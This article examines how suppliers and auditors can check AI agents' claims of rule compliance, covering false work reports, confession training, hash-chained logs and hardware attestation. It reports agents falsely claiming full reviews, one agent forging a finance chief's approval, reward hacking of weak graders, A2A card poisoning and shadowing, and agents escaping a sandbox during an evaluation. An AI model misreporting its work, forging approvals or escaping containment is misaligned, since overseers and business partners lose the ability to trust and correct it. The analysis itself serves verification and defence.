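The false claims also concealed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted errors in the files, and across all 12 models, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work increased the number of files they covered, but didn't make them more honest about the reviews they still left incomplete.

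These rates come from five scenarios, which the team made large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They shouldn't be read as the rates for a purchasing agent handling one invoice. But they show that current proprietary models make false claims about their own work without being instructed to deceive, even when the truth was available to them.

The companies' own figures are harder to use. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonest reports, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When given a broken search tool, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention the problem. These ratios suggest progress, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a supplier can't work out from a ratio how many of Astra's reports to expect to be false. Anthropic found that under 0.01% of the Opus 5 outputs it monitored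 seriously misrepresented how the model had reached its answer. That rate is a share of all monitored outputs, and in the great majority of them there was presumably nothing to hide. It also counts only the cases that monitoring caught.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Most reports contain several claims, so the share of individual claims that are false or unsupported is lower. One agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line confirming that the checker had looked at 236 files, and reported "All clean." That line didn't show whether the code had passed, and a later run found a formatting error.

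### What a report of compliance is worth

The supplier never learns directly whether the agent broke a rule. It sees a report of compliance and has to work out how likely a violation is given that report. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let V be a violation and R a report of compliance:

P(V | R) = P(R | V) × P(V) / [P(R | V) × P(V) + P(R | not V) × P(not V)]

Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 43.6% of runs, as the open models did with persistence and a rule in a document. Suppose also that it reports compliance after 34% of violations (60 of 178) and after every run in which it complied. Out of 1,000 runs, 436 would contain a violation, and about 148 of those would end in a false report of compliance. The other 564 runs would end in a true report. The supplier would therefore receive about 712 reports of compliance, and about 21% of them would be false.

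This is only an illustration. Lee and colleagues chose the 178 runs from tasks on which a model broke the rule with persistence but not without it, and took at most ten per model for each position of the rule. Other violations might lead to false reports more or less often. The sample also includes rules that the user stated, while the 43.6% applies only to rules in documents.

The assumption about compliant runs matters too. An agent that kept a rule by stopping early might report that the task is unfinished without mentioning the rule. If only half of the compliant runs produced a report of compliance, the chance that a run with such a report had broken the rule would rise to 34%. The chance would also be about a third if the supplier counted every report without an admission of a violation as clean, because 111 of the 178 reports would then pass.

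How much the report adds depends heavily on how often the agent breaks rules, which can change with the framing of the task. At the 8.5% violation rate for rules stated by the user, the same calculation gives 3%. With each model's own figures for document rules, it gives about 1% for GLM 5.3 Flash and 75% for gpt-oss-120b, though these rest on only 10 and 20 judged reports. A supplier that doesn't know which model wrote the report can't tell which of these figures applies.

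The file reviews require no such assumptions about false reports. The proprietary models opened every file in 210 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 259 others. Even if they also claimed a full review in all 210, 55% of their full-review claims would have been false.

### Training a model to confess

Training may be part of why agents make false reports. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. A grader that can't tell whether the model did the work may score it higher for reporting success than for reporting a gap. Smyth and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results, but they didn't test it.

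OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a separate report on the answer, called a confession. The confession has three parts:

1. A list of all the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones.
2. An assessment of whether the answer satisfied each of them, with reasons.
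3. A list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate grading model scores the confession only for honesty, based on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets a further reward for the admission.

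In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels each sentence with the required word count, but the first sentence, labeled "(12)", has 11 words. A grader that relied on the labels would give the letter full marks. In its confession, the model lists the word counts as a requirement and states that it did not meet them.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It reports an average "false negative" probability of 4.4%, which is the probability that the model broke an instruction and also failed to confess, out of all the test cases, including those in which it complied. To get the share of violations that the model hid, we have to divide this figure by the violation rate. If the model had broken instructions in half of the tests, it would have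 hidden 8.8% of its violations, and if it had broken them in a tenth of the tests, 44%.

Suppose the violation rate was 43.6%, as in the earlier calculation, and the model never confessed falsely. The chance of a violation would then be 7% when the model didn't confess, compared with 21% when it gave an ordinary report of compliance. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so they show only how much a better reporting channel could help.

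OpenAI tested whether a model could learn to fool the confession grader as it learns to fool the answer grader. A weak model graded both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak grader in its answers, which earned higher scores from that grader while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations.

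OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent invented one. This is plausible for the letter, where anyone can count the words, but less convincing where a lie needs no supporting detail. "Two managers approved the payment" is no harder to write than the truth, and a grader without access to the approval records can't detect the lie. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept, so it doesn't settle whether confessions would stay honest under more training.

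OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't recognised its mistake. If so, the remaining failures are mostly honest mistakes, which a reward for honesty can't remove. A purchasing agent that doesn't know a manager has left will leave the resulting violation out of its confession too.

In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes admitted in its confession to behaviour it had hidden in its answer. The supplier would receive the answer, but would see the confession only if the manufacturer passed it on. OpenAI had also tried to make ordinary answers more honest by giving models impossible tasks in training and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models were released after that work and still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

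### Comparing the report with the records

Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. It uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the kinds of false claim the team had found in other sessions. Judged by the team's own labels, the detector caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When the team gave Astra the same records and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%.

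The manufacturer could run a detector like this on its purchasing agent, though it would help more with the payment rule than with the honesty rule. The supplier couldn't run it without the manufacturer's records.

The comparison also fails if the agent can write the records itself. In one Unfinished-Bench run, Muse Glimmer 30B had to file a regulatory return that still needed the finance chief's signature. The agent falsely noted in the file that he had approved the return by email, then submitted the return. Its final report presented the approval as fact, so a check against the file would have found no discrepancy.

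## Signed declarations, logs and receipts

The bearing supplier needs evidence that neither the purchasing agent nor the manufacturer can alter without being detected. Signatures can provide some of it. Operators sign descriptions of their agents before the agents act, and software can sign a record of each action as the agent takes it.

### Capability cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and work together. Its *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the Agent Card, in which an operator advertises its agent's identity, skills, web address and login requirements. Agents then cooperate based on these "declared capabilities", without access to each other's plans, memory or tools. The card may therefore be the only information the supplier's agent has about the purchasing agent before they start to negotiate.

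An A2A agent card has no required field for a policy. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the required fields include a name, a description, a version and a list of skills, while signatures are optional. The manufacturer would have to mention its two-approval rule in the description or list it as a skill. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that A2A doesn't define what skills mean. Each skill has a name, some tags and some examples, which the reader has to interpret.

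Ghumare describes two attacks that use these cards. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address, so other agents send their work to the attacker. In "context poisoning", an attacker hides instructions in the card's text, which another agent's model reads as part of its prompt.

A signature helps against shadowing. The signer first puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that copies of the same card have identical bytes. The recipient does the same before checking the signature, and the check fails if the address has changed. But an attacker can remove the signature, and according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, A2A asks clients to verify signatures only when a card has them. An attacker can also sign the altered card with a different key. In Ghumare's sample code, the signature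 block gives the address where readers fetch the key, so an attacker could replace it with their own.

The supplier therefore has to know which key belongs to the manufacturer before it reads the card. According to Ghumare, the reader first verifies the signature and then separately decides whether to trust the organisation that holds the key.

Even with the right key, checking the signature doesn't show whether the card is true. If the card promises two approvals for every large payment, the check gives the same result whether the agent has always obtained them or never has. The supplier does gain proof of what the manufacturer promised, which could matter in a dispute.

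### Read-only hints

The manufacturer also relies on other companies' declarations. Its agent may use suppliers' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The supplier runs a server that offers the tools, and the manufacturer runs a client that passes the model's requests to the server. The server can attach annotations that describe how each tool behaves. A post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project lists four such hints, with cautious defaults for tools that have none.

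| Hint | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes |

Suppose a supplier offers a manufacturer a tool called "check_stock" and marks it read-only, but the tool also reserves 500 bearings and bills the manufacturer for them. If the manufacturer's client software skips confirmation for read-only tools, the agent can call this one without human approval.

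The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, *Tools*, requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's developer reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, applies the same caution even to a tool's display title.

This rule is open to an objection that MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers raised when the project first discussed annotations. He doubted that a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The project decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much to rely on it. In practice, according to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust any installed server and make no finer distinctions. A manufacturer that installs a supplier's server to get quotes would therefore also be accepting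 the supplier's read-only labels.

When a client needs a guarantee, the MCP project recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. For the stock tool, the manufacturer could require a separate login for placing orders and withhold it from the agent. A false label would then do no harm, as long as the supplier's server enforced the login. If it didn't, the manufacturer would have to refuse orders that arrived without the login.

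### Attestation tokens for agents

The IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a format for signed claims about a device or program, but it has no claims specific to AI models or agents. Two individual Internet-Drafts propose adding some. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF. These drafts are not standards, and they expire after six months unless updated.

*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), a draft that has since expired, proposed claims for an agent's capabilities and its "policy constraints". One example constraint is "explainability_required: true". No chip can measure this by hashing a file, so anyone relying on the claim must trust whoever filled in the token. The draft also provides for endorsements by an outside authority, but the authority's signature may cover only the schema (the definition of the format), not the claims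 themselves.

In *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) prefer claims that a verifier can check. Their token can contain a hash of the model's weights, a hash of the policy on which inputs the agent may receive, and a list of the services it may call. They recommend that a protected part of the machine report the model's hash, so that the hash doesn't come from the agent itself.

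Some of these claims are weaker than they look. Messous and colleagues advise hashing the model file on disk, not the copy in memory, so the hash wouldn't reveal a change made after the model is loaded. If the agent uses a proprietary model over the internet, the operator has no file to hash, so the token gives the model's name instead, and the verifier compares it with a statement from the provider. A claim about how long the operator keeps data is just text such as "24h".

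The draft recommends tying the claims to hardware "where available" but does not require it. Without that tie, the manufacturer's own software could fill in every field and sign the result. The draft's expiry date was 27 August 2026.

### Linking records in a chain

Cards, hints and tokens describe an agent in advance. To find out what the purchasing agent did in June, the supplier or an auditor needs records from June. A signed record of one action or decision is called a receipt. Signing each receipt separately prevents outsiders from altering it, but anyone with access to the files could still delete one without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes some deletions visible by including the previous record's hash in each new one:

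h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the i-th entry, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on all the entries before it, and the software signs each new hash as it writes the entry.

For example, a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment amount, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0, and the purchasing agent makes payments of $4,815, $7,260 and $1,140.

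- h_1: 7 × 0 + 4,815 = 4,815, which gives 815.
- h_2: 7 × 815 + 7,260 = 12,965, which gives 965.
- h_3: 7 × 965 + 1,140 = 7,895, which gives 895.

Suppose the $7,260 payment had only one approval, and someone wants to hide this. They could remove the entry, move it elsewhere in the log, or change the amount to $4,950, which needs no approvals. Each edit changes the hashes that follow.

| Log | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 |
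|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 815 | 965 | 895 |
| Second payment changed to $4,950 | 815 | 655 | 725 |
| Second payment removed | 815 | 845 | none |
| Second and third payments swapped | 815 | 845 | 175 |

If someone edits the file but leaves the old hashes in it, anyone can recompute the hashes and see that they don't match. If the editor also replaces the hashes, the new ones won't match the old signatures, and no one can produce new signatures without the signing key.

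The toy function is too weak for real use because a payment of $8,260 would give the same h_2 as one of $7,260. Real logs use a cryptographic function such as SHA-256 and hash the whole record, including the date, the payee and the approvals.

### What the chain misses

The chain can't reveal a payment that the software never recorded. If the agent pays $7,260 through a browser with a saved company card and the recorder monitors only the payment tool, the log contains two payments and the hashes 815 and 845. An agent that made only those two payments would produce the same log.

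The end of the chain is also unprotected. If someone deletes the third payment, the remaining hashes, 815 and 965, are still correct. A reader can't tell that a third entry existed unless they have seen its hash or know how many entries to expect.

Because the manufacturer holds the signing key, it could change $7,260 to $4,950, recompute the hashes as 655 and 725, and sign them again. The new chain would pass every check, and only someone who had kept one of the old hashes, 965 or 895, could show that it had replaced another. The manufacturer could also keep both versions from the start, showing the one that ends in 895 to its bank and the one that ends in 725 to its auditor. The bank and the auditor could detect this only by comparing their final hashes.

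A hash chain also preserves entries whether or not they are true. In Unfinished-Bench, an agent noted an approval that its finance chief had never given. If the agent had added that note to a hash chain, every link would have been valid.

### Timestamps, public logs and countersignatures

Most of these gaps exist because one party controls the whole record. An outsider who keeps even one hash can narrow some of them.

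A timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. Suppose the manufacturer gets a timestamp for the hash 895 at 6pm on Monday. If it rewrites the log on Wednesday, it can't get a Monday timestamp for the new hash, 725. Timestamps on a fixed schedule also help reveal deletions at the end of the chain. If the manufacturer has promised a timestamp every day at 6pm and waits until Wednesday to delete Monday's last payment, it has no timestamp from Monday evening that matches the shortened log.

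The authority doesn't check what the hash represents or whether the same customer has submitted another hash. The manufacturer could have had both 895 and 725 timestamped on Monday and chosen between them later. Timestamps therefore limit later changes, but they don't prevent an operator from preparing two histories in advance.

Public transparency logs address the problem of two histories. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, in which public logs list the certificates that identify websites. These logs arrange their entries in a tree. With four entries, the log hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes together to get a single value called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the fourth entry and the pair hash of the first two. The reader hashes the third entry, combines it with the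 supplied hashes, and checks that the result equals the root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

If the manufacturer submits its latest hash to such a log every day, the supplier and the auditor can look up the same value. If it submitted both 895 and 725 on the same day, anyone who looked up its entries in the public log could find the conflict. The log's operator could still show different roots to different readers, so readers have to compare roots or rely on independent witnesses that sign each root they see.

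A public log contains only what somebody submits, so by itself it doesn't reveal a payment that nobody recorded. Certificate Transparency addresses this problem by having browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without evidence of logging. The supplier could likewise refuse any order without proof that its hash is in the log. This would work for orders, which need the supplier's cooperation, but not for an email that the supplier has already read.

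Publishing hashes can also give away trade secrets. Sokolov (2026) warns in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* that anyone who can guess a supplier or an amount can test the guess against a published hash. There are only a million possible amounts below $10,000, counted in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. To prevent this, the manufacturer can add a secret random value to each record before hashing it, and disclose that value only to people allowed to check the record.

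The receiving party can also countersign the record. When the $7,260 arrives, the supplier's software signs a receipt that states the amount, the invoice number and the manufacturer's current hash, 965. If the manufacturer later alters or removes either of the first two payments, its record will contradict the supplier's copy, even if the first payment went to someone else. The third payment remains unprotected until another recipient countersigns a later hash.

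Recipients can also expose actions that the manufacturer left out of its log. The supplier has the emails it received, and the manufacturer's bank lists every payment from the account. An auditor who compares the log with the bank and card statements will find the payment made through the browser. For the payment rule, this comparison is probably more useful than any of the cryptography, because the bank records payments whether or not the agent's software does.

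The supplier's records cover only its own dealings with the manufacturer, and many actions, such as reading a confidential file, have no outside recipient. A sister company might countersign whatever the manufacturer asked it to. The supplier can also confirm only what it could observe, such as that $7,260 arrived, but not that two managers approved the payment. If the supplier countersigns an email that contains an invented competitor quote, it confirms that it received the email. This doesn't show that the quote was false, but if the competitor later said it had made no such offer, the manufacturer couldn't deny having sent the email.

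### Testing Asqav's claim about omissions

Asqav is an open-source toolkit for recording the actions of agents written in Python. According to Help Net Security's *Asqav*, it signs each action, includes a timestamp with each signature and links the entries in a hash chain. The signing method is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Developers can also block some types of action or require a minimum number of people to approve a critical one, which would suit the manufacturer's two-approval rule.

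João André Gomes Marques, who wrote Asqav, told Help Net Security that altering or omitting any entry breaks the chain, so the log no longer verifies. That is true if someone removes the $7,260 payment from the middle of a finished log and can't re-sign the rest, but not if an action never produced an entry. Developers choose what Asqav signs by marking a function in the code or wrapping a sequence of steps in a session. If they mark the payment tool but not the browser, a purchase through the browser leaves the chain unbroken.

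Deleting the latest entries wouldn't break the chain either, so a verifier would need the last hash from another source to notice. Asqav normally sends entries to an online service, which can keep that hash outside the agent's machine. When the service is unreachable, Asqav signs actions locally and queues them until the connection returns. An operator could delete the newest queued entries before they were sent, and the earlier ones would still be correctly linked.

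The quantum-resistant signatures make it harder for outsiders to forge an entry, but they don't prevent omissions, which require no forgery. Marques is right about tampering by someone without the key, which is a real threat to a company's logs. But a supplier has more reason to worry about the company that holds the key and decides which functions to mark.

### Binding records to the machine

A chained log doesn't identify the software that wrote it, but remote attestation can. Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 discuss how much more believable this makes the log. Like the token proposals, they are individual drafts, not standards.

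*On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording* (Kamimura, 2026) distinguishes evidence about a system's state from evidence about its behaviour. Remote attestation can show that the manufacturer's server had the approved software at 9:00 on Monday, but not what the agent did afterwards. A log can list the agent's actions from Monday to Friday, but a reader can't tell from the log alone whether the software that wrote it was genuine.

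Kamimura explicitly does not claim that an attestation and a log together show that the approved software wrote a true log. Someone could compromise the server after the attestation, or the logging software could have a bug or leave out selected events. The log could also come from a different machine. In what Kamimura calls a relay attack, an intermediary passes the verifier's requests to an uncompromised server while a compromised one does the work and writes the log. The draft defines no method for tying a log to an attested machine. Kamimura's organisation promotes its own logging protocol, so acknowledging these weaknesses goes against its interest.

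Sokolov's draft proposes a signed record of each action, called an "action evidence package". Sokolov acknowledges that its main weakness is that the software that acts also writes the record. The record remains a self-report until someone binds it to platform evidence that an independent verifier has appraised.

Sokolov's example is a payment. Suppose a manager signs a mandate that lets the purchasing agent pay the bearing supplier up to $8,000 before Friday. When the payment instruction is about to take effect, a recorder creates a record containing hashes of five things:

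1. the mandate
2. the payment instruction
3. the result that the payment service returned
4. the previous record, if the operator keeps a chain
5. the evidence about the platform

The verifier appraises the platform. The relying party then checks that the mandate is valid and covers the payee and amount, that the hashes match the records it has seen, and that nobody has used the same action number before. Sokolov keeps the two results separate because the platform can still pass its appraisal when the payment is unauthorised, for example if someone attaches the wrong mandate to it.

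Referring to the platform evidence in the record isn't enough to bind the two, because the manufacturer could later write a false record that refers to the same genuine evidence. To prevent this, the platform must also include a hash of the outcome in the evidence it signs. A different outcome would then have a hash that doesn't match the signed one.

Sokolov tested this part of the design with a software imitation of a TPM, a security chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them, and with Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison accepted the evidence when it contained the expected outcome hash, and rejected it when Sokolov substituted a different outcome or changed one byte of the signed data. The trial didn't use the proposed record format, and Veraison didn't check whether a payment was authorised, so the trial shows only that the link between outcome and platform can work.

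The trial also showed that the Veraison component Sokolov used didn't compare the random number in the evidence with the one it had sent, so an old report with a valid signature could have passed as current. The omission was in a community-maintained example and is easy to correct, but a supplier who saw only the result "affirming" wouldn't have known about it.

Sokolov acknowledges that binding a record to a platform doesn't make the reported action an independently observed fact. The record's value as evidence depends on where the recorder gets its information. If it receives the payment service's response directly, the record is good evidence that the service accepted the payment. If it copies the words "two managers approved" from the agent's message, the platform signs a hash of the agent's self-report.

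## Hardware proof that a named guardrail ran

The platform's signature would be more useful to the bearing supplier if it covered a decision by known code instead of the agent's own words. The manufacturer can arrange this by running the check in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. An administrator who controls the operating system can't read or change what happens inside the TEE, and the hardware can sign a statement of which code it loaded there.

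*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, by Jin, Duan and colleagues, describes and tests a complete system of this kind. The system is meant for a user who gets advice from another person's agent on a messaging platform. The agent's developer claims that a guardrail checks every answer, but may have misconfigured it or left it out. The user can't inspect the agent to find out, because the developer treats its prompt as a trade secret. The bearing supplier is in the same position with the purchasing agent.

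### From loading to verification

Jin and colleagues divide the software into a public wrapper program, f, and the private agent. The wrapper contains the guardrail and sends the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through it. For the purchasing agent, one exchange with the supplier would take seven steps.

1. The manufacturer loads f into an enclave, the isolated area that a TEE sets aside for one program.
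2. The hardware hashes f as it loads and keeps the result, the measurement m.
3. The wrapper takes in the private agent as a secret input.
4. The supplier's email, x, arrives. The agent drafts a reply, the guardrail checks it, and the wrapper produces the final response, r.
5. The wrapper computes a commitment to both texts, d = Hash(x, r).
6. The wrapper requests an attestation document from the hardware. The document contains m and d, and the hardware signs it with a key that the manufacturer can't read.
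7. The supplier verifies the document.

Verification takes three checks. The signature must trace back to the TEE provider's root certificate, m must match the hash of the published wrapper, and d must match the hash of the supplier's email and the reply it received. If all three pass, the supplier knows that this wrapper produced this reply to this email. Somebody must also have read the wrapper's source code and confirmed that no reply can leave it without passing through the guardrail.

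The agent is loaded after the measurement, so m is the same for any agent, which keeps the prompt private. The manufacturer could therefore swap in a different agent between two emails, and both proofs would be valid. Jin and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage over attestable audits, which prove that a particular model passed a set of tests.

### Tampering, speed and cost

The team built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use a wide range of tools, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. To test the proofs, the team changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation document 100 times, and the response after signing 100 times. Verification correctly failed every time.

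These tests show that the team connected the parts correctly. They show little else, because changing hashed or signed data always makes verification fail, and a developer who wanted to deceive users would leave that data alone and target the agent instead.

Running inside the enclave added 25% to 38% to the time each task took.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
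| Writing a reply (safety test) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing a reply (fact test) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. The percentages are rough because the times varied widely between runs. A supplier waiting for an email wouldn't notice even the five seconds that fact-checking adds to a reply.

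The enclave needed an Amazon machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave. The enclave needs a larger machine mainly because it has to hold its entire operating system and all its software in memory. The larger machine costs only about $140 a month, so neither speed nor cost is a good reason for a company that pays thousands of invoices to refuse the enclave.

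### Unsafe answers with valid proofs

Jin and colleagues also measured how well the two guardrails worked. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. On a public set of conversations between users and chatbots, it flagged 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. If the wrapper blocks only what the guardrail flags, about 46% of unsafe items would get through, each with a proof as valid as the one for a harmless answer.

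The same figures imply that a little under a quarter of the test items were unsafe. Among the items the guardrail labelled safe, 13% were unsafe. A valid proof that the guardrail ran and labelled an item safe therefore lowers a user's estimate of the chance that the item is unsafe by somewhat less than half.

Loki, an open-source tool, picks out the factual claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence. It caught 81% of the false answers but also rejected 39% of the true ones. It wouldn't help much with the manufacturer's honesty rule, because a competitor's private quote for bearings isn't on the web.

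These rates all come from tests in which nobody tried to get past the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could do so, because the system requires the guardrail to be open source. The manufacturer could run its own copy, test invented competitor quotes in hundreds of wordings, and note which ones the guardrail accepts. It could then put a successful wording into the agent's private prompt. Every misleading email would carry a valid proof, and the supplier couldn't see the prompt that produced it.

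Keeping the guardrail secret would make it harder for a developer to practise evading it, but the supplier could not then link the measurement to code that anyone outside the manufacturer had read. An auditor could read the secret code and vouch for its hash, but the design is meant to avoid relying on a trusted third party. Jin and colleagues suggest that users demand proofs for guardrails that the research community recommends. This would do more to prevent the use of weak guardrails than to stop a developer who has time to practise evading a good one.

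### Gaps in the wrapper and outside models

A flaw in the wrapper could defeat even a good guardrail. The private agent runs inside the enclave alongside the code that is supposed to control it, and OpenClaw can execute commands. If the agent could run its own program there, it might bypass the guardrail or request a signature for text that the guardrail never checked. Jin and colleagues propose letting developers add only prompts and other material that can't execute. The purchasing agent's payment tool would then have to be part of the public wrapper, as would every later change to the tool.

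The measurement also doesn't cover any model that runs elsewhere. In the experiments, the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran on outside servers that the enclave reached over the internet, with Llama Guard accessed through a service called OpenRouter. The measured code therefore establishes that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the answer, but not which model produced that answer.

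The wrapper can check the outside service's certificate, which shows that the wrapper reached the right company but not what the company ran. If the guardrail's model ran inside the enclave, the measurement would cover its weights. That would require a much larger machine, so the cost figures above don't apply to this setup.

In the demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token and requests an attested answer. The agent advises against it, writes "tee_verified: true" and states that the attestation contains its exact response. But in the conversation printed in the paper, the visible and attested answers are worded differently after the opening "No".

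The team may have edited the conversation for print. But the two copies of the answer could also differ in use, because the agent writes it once for the attestation tool and once for the user. The guardrail checks both copies, so this does little harm here. The line "tee_verified: true" is only text that the model wrote. A user who wants the hardware's evidence has to request the full document and compare the hashes.

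### The TRACE record

Jin and colleagues' proof covers one reply. AgenTrust's *TRACE* (Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, 2026) is a draft specification for a signed record of a longer piece of work. Each record uses the Entity Attestation Token format, and the published example describes an agent that processes payments.

| Field | What it holds in the example |
|---|---|
| eat_profile | The version of the TRACE format |
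| iat | The time of issue |
| subject | The agent's identity |
| model | The model's provider, name and version, and a hash of its weights |
| runtime | The type of TEE, the measurement, and an address for the chip maker's data |
| policy | A hash of the policy files, their version, and the enforcement mode |
| data_class | A label for the data's sensitivity, here "confidential" |
| tool_transcript | A hash of the record of tool calls, and the number of calls |
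| build_provenance | The system that built the software, a rating of the build process, and a hash |
| appraisal | The verifier's name, its verdict, and the rules it applied |
| transparency | The address of the record's entry in a public log |
| cnf | The public key that belongs to the record |

AgenTrust describes every field as independently verifiable, but this is truer of some fields than others. The chip produces the measurement, while somebody has to choose the label for the data's sensitivity. The example also includes a hash of Claude Sonnet 4.6's weights. Anthropic doesn't publish those weights, so a manufacturer renting the model would have to copy the hash from Anthropic and couldn't check it.

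OPAQUE, a company that sells TEE-based software for AI, introduced the TRACE specification in June 2026. According to OPAQUE (2026), its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads the work, and the founding collaborators include AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August 2026 that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would provide vendor-neutral governance.

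The announcements first named an industry coalition as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OPAQUE and the foundation have since removed every mention of the coalition. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems can download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many companies use it.

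OPAQUE and the chip makers stand to gain if customers start to demand hardware-backed records. Siddique (2026) is open about this in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*. He proposes keeping the software that produces evidence free while companies charge for vouching for the evidence. He acknowledges that a commercial authority would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid.

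### What the policy field establishes

The policy field depends on the software that fills it in. AgenTrust describes its own implementation, a gateway between an agent and its tools, in *cMCP* (2026). The operator writes rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. Before the gateway handles any tool call, it includes its own code, the rules and its settings in the hardware's report. It then allows each call, denies it or blanks out part of it, and adds the decision to a hash chain. At the end of the session, it signs a TRACE record with a key that never leaves the TEE.

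A supplier who knows the hash of the manufacturer's approved rule files can compare it with the hash in the record. If they match, the gateway loaded those files and not laxer ones that an administrator had substituted. This is better evidence than an ordinary log, because the same administrator could change both the rules and the log.

A matching hash doesn't show that the gateway enforced the rules. In the default "enforcing" mode, the gateway blocks forbidden calls. In "advisory" mode it logs the violation but lets the call proceed, and in "silent" mode it evaluates the rules but neither logs nor blocks anything. AgenTrust's quick-start instructions use advisory mode to make the first run easier. The rule files, and so their hash, can be the same in all three modes. TRACE records list the mode in a separate entry, so a supplier who checks only the hash could accept a $7,260 payment that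 the rules forbade but the gateway let through.

The hardware behind a record can also be weaker than "attested" suggests, or absent. In software mode, the gateway runs on any computer and signs its records without hardware proof. With real hardware and default settings, it uses the first type it detects. It checks first for Microsoft's confidential cloud machines, then for a TPM, which AgenTrust rates as medium assurance, and then for AMD's and Intel's TEEs, which AgenTrust rates as high. The supplier has to check the runtime field to see which type was used.

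If the agent fills in the number of approvals, the gateway's decision rests on a self-report, even when the gateway enforces the rule. The record's summary of calls lists each tool's name, the class of data and the decision, so the supplier could see that the gateway allowed a payment but not how large it was. Siddique adds that the record currently stops at the gateway, so it doesn't cover what the payment service did with the request. The project plans to address this later.

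### A sandbox with an unnoticed way out

OPAQUE's announcement of TRACE cites a July 2026 break-in in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OPAQUE, OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for the test, and the models found an unexpected path out of the environment meant to contain them. OPAQUE concludes that written policies and sandbox configurations alone don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did.

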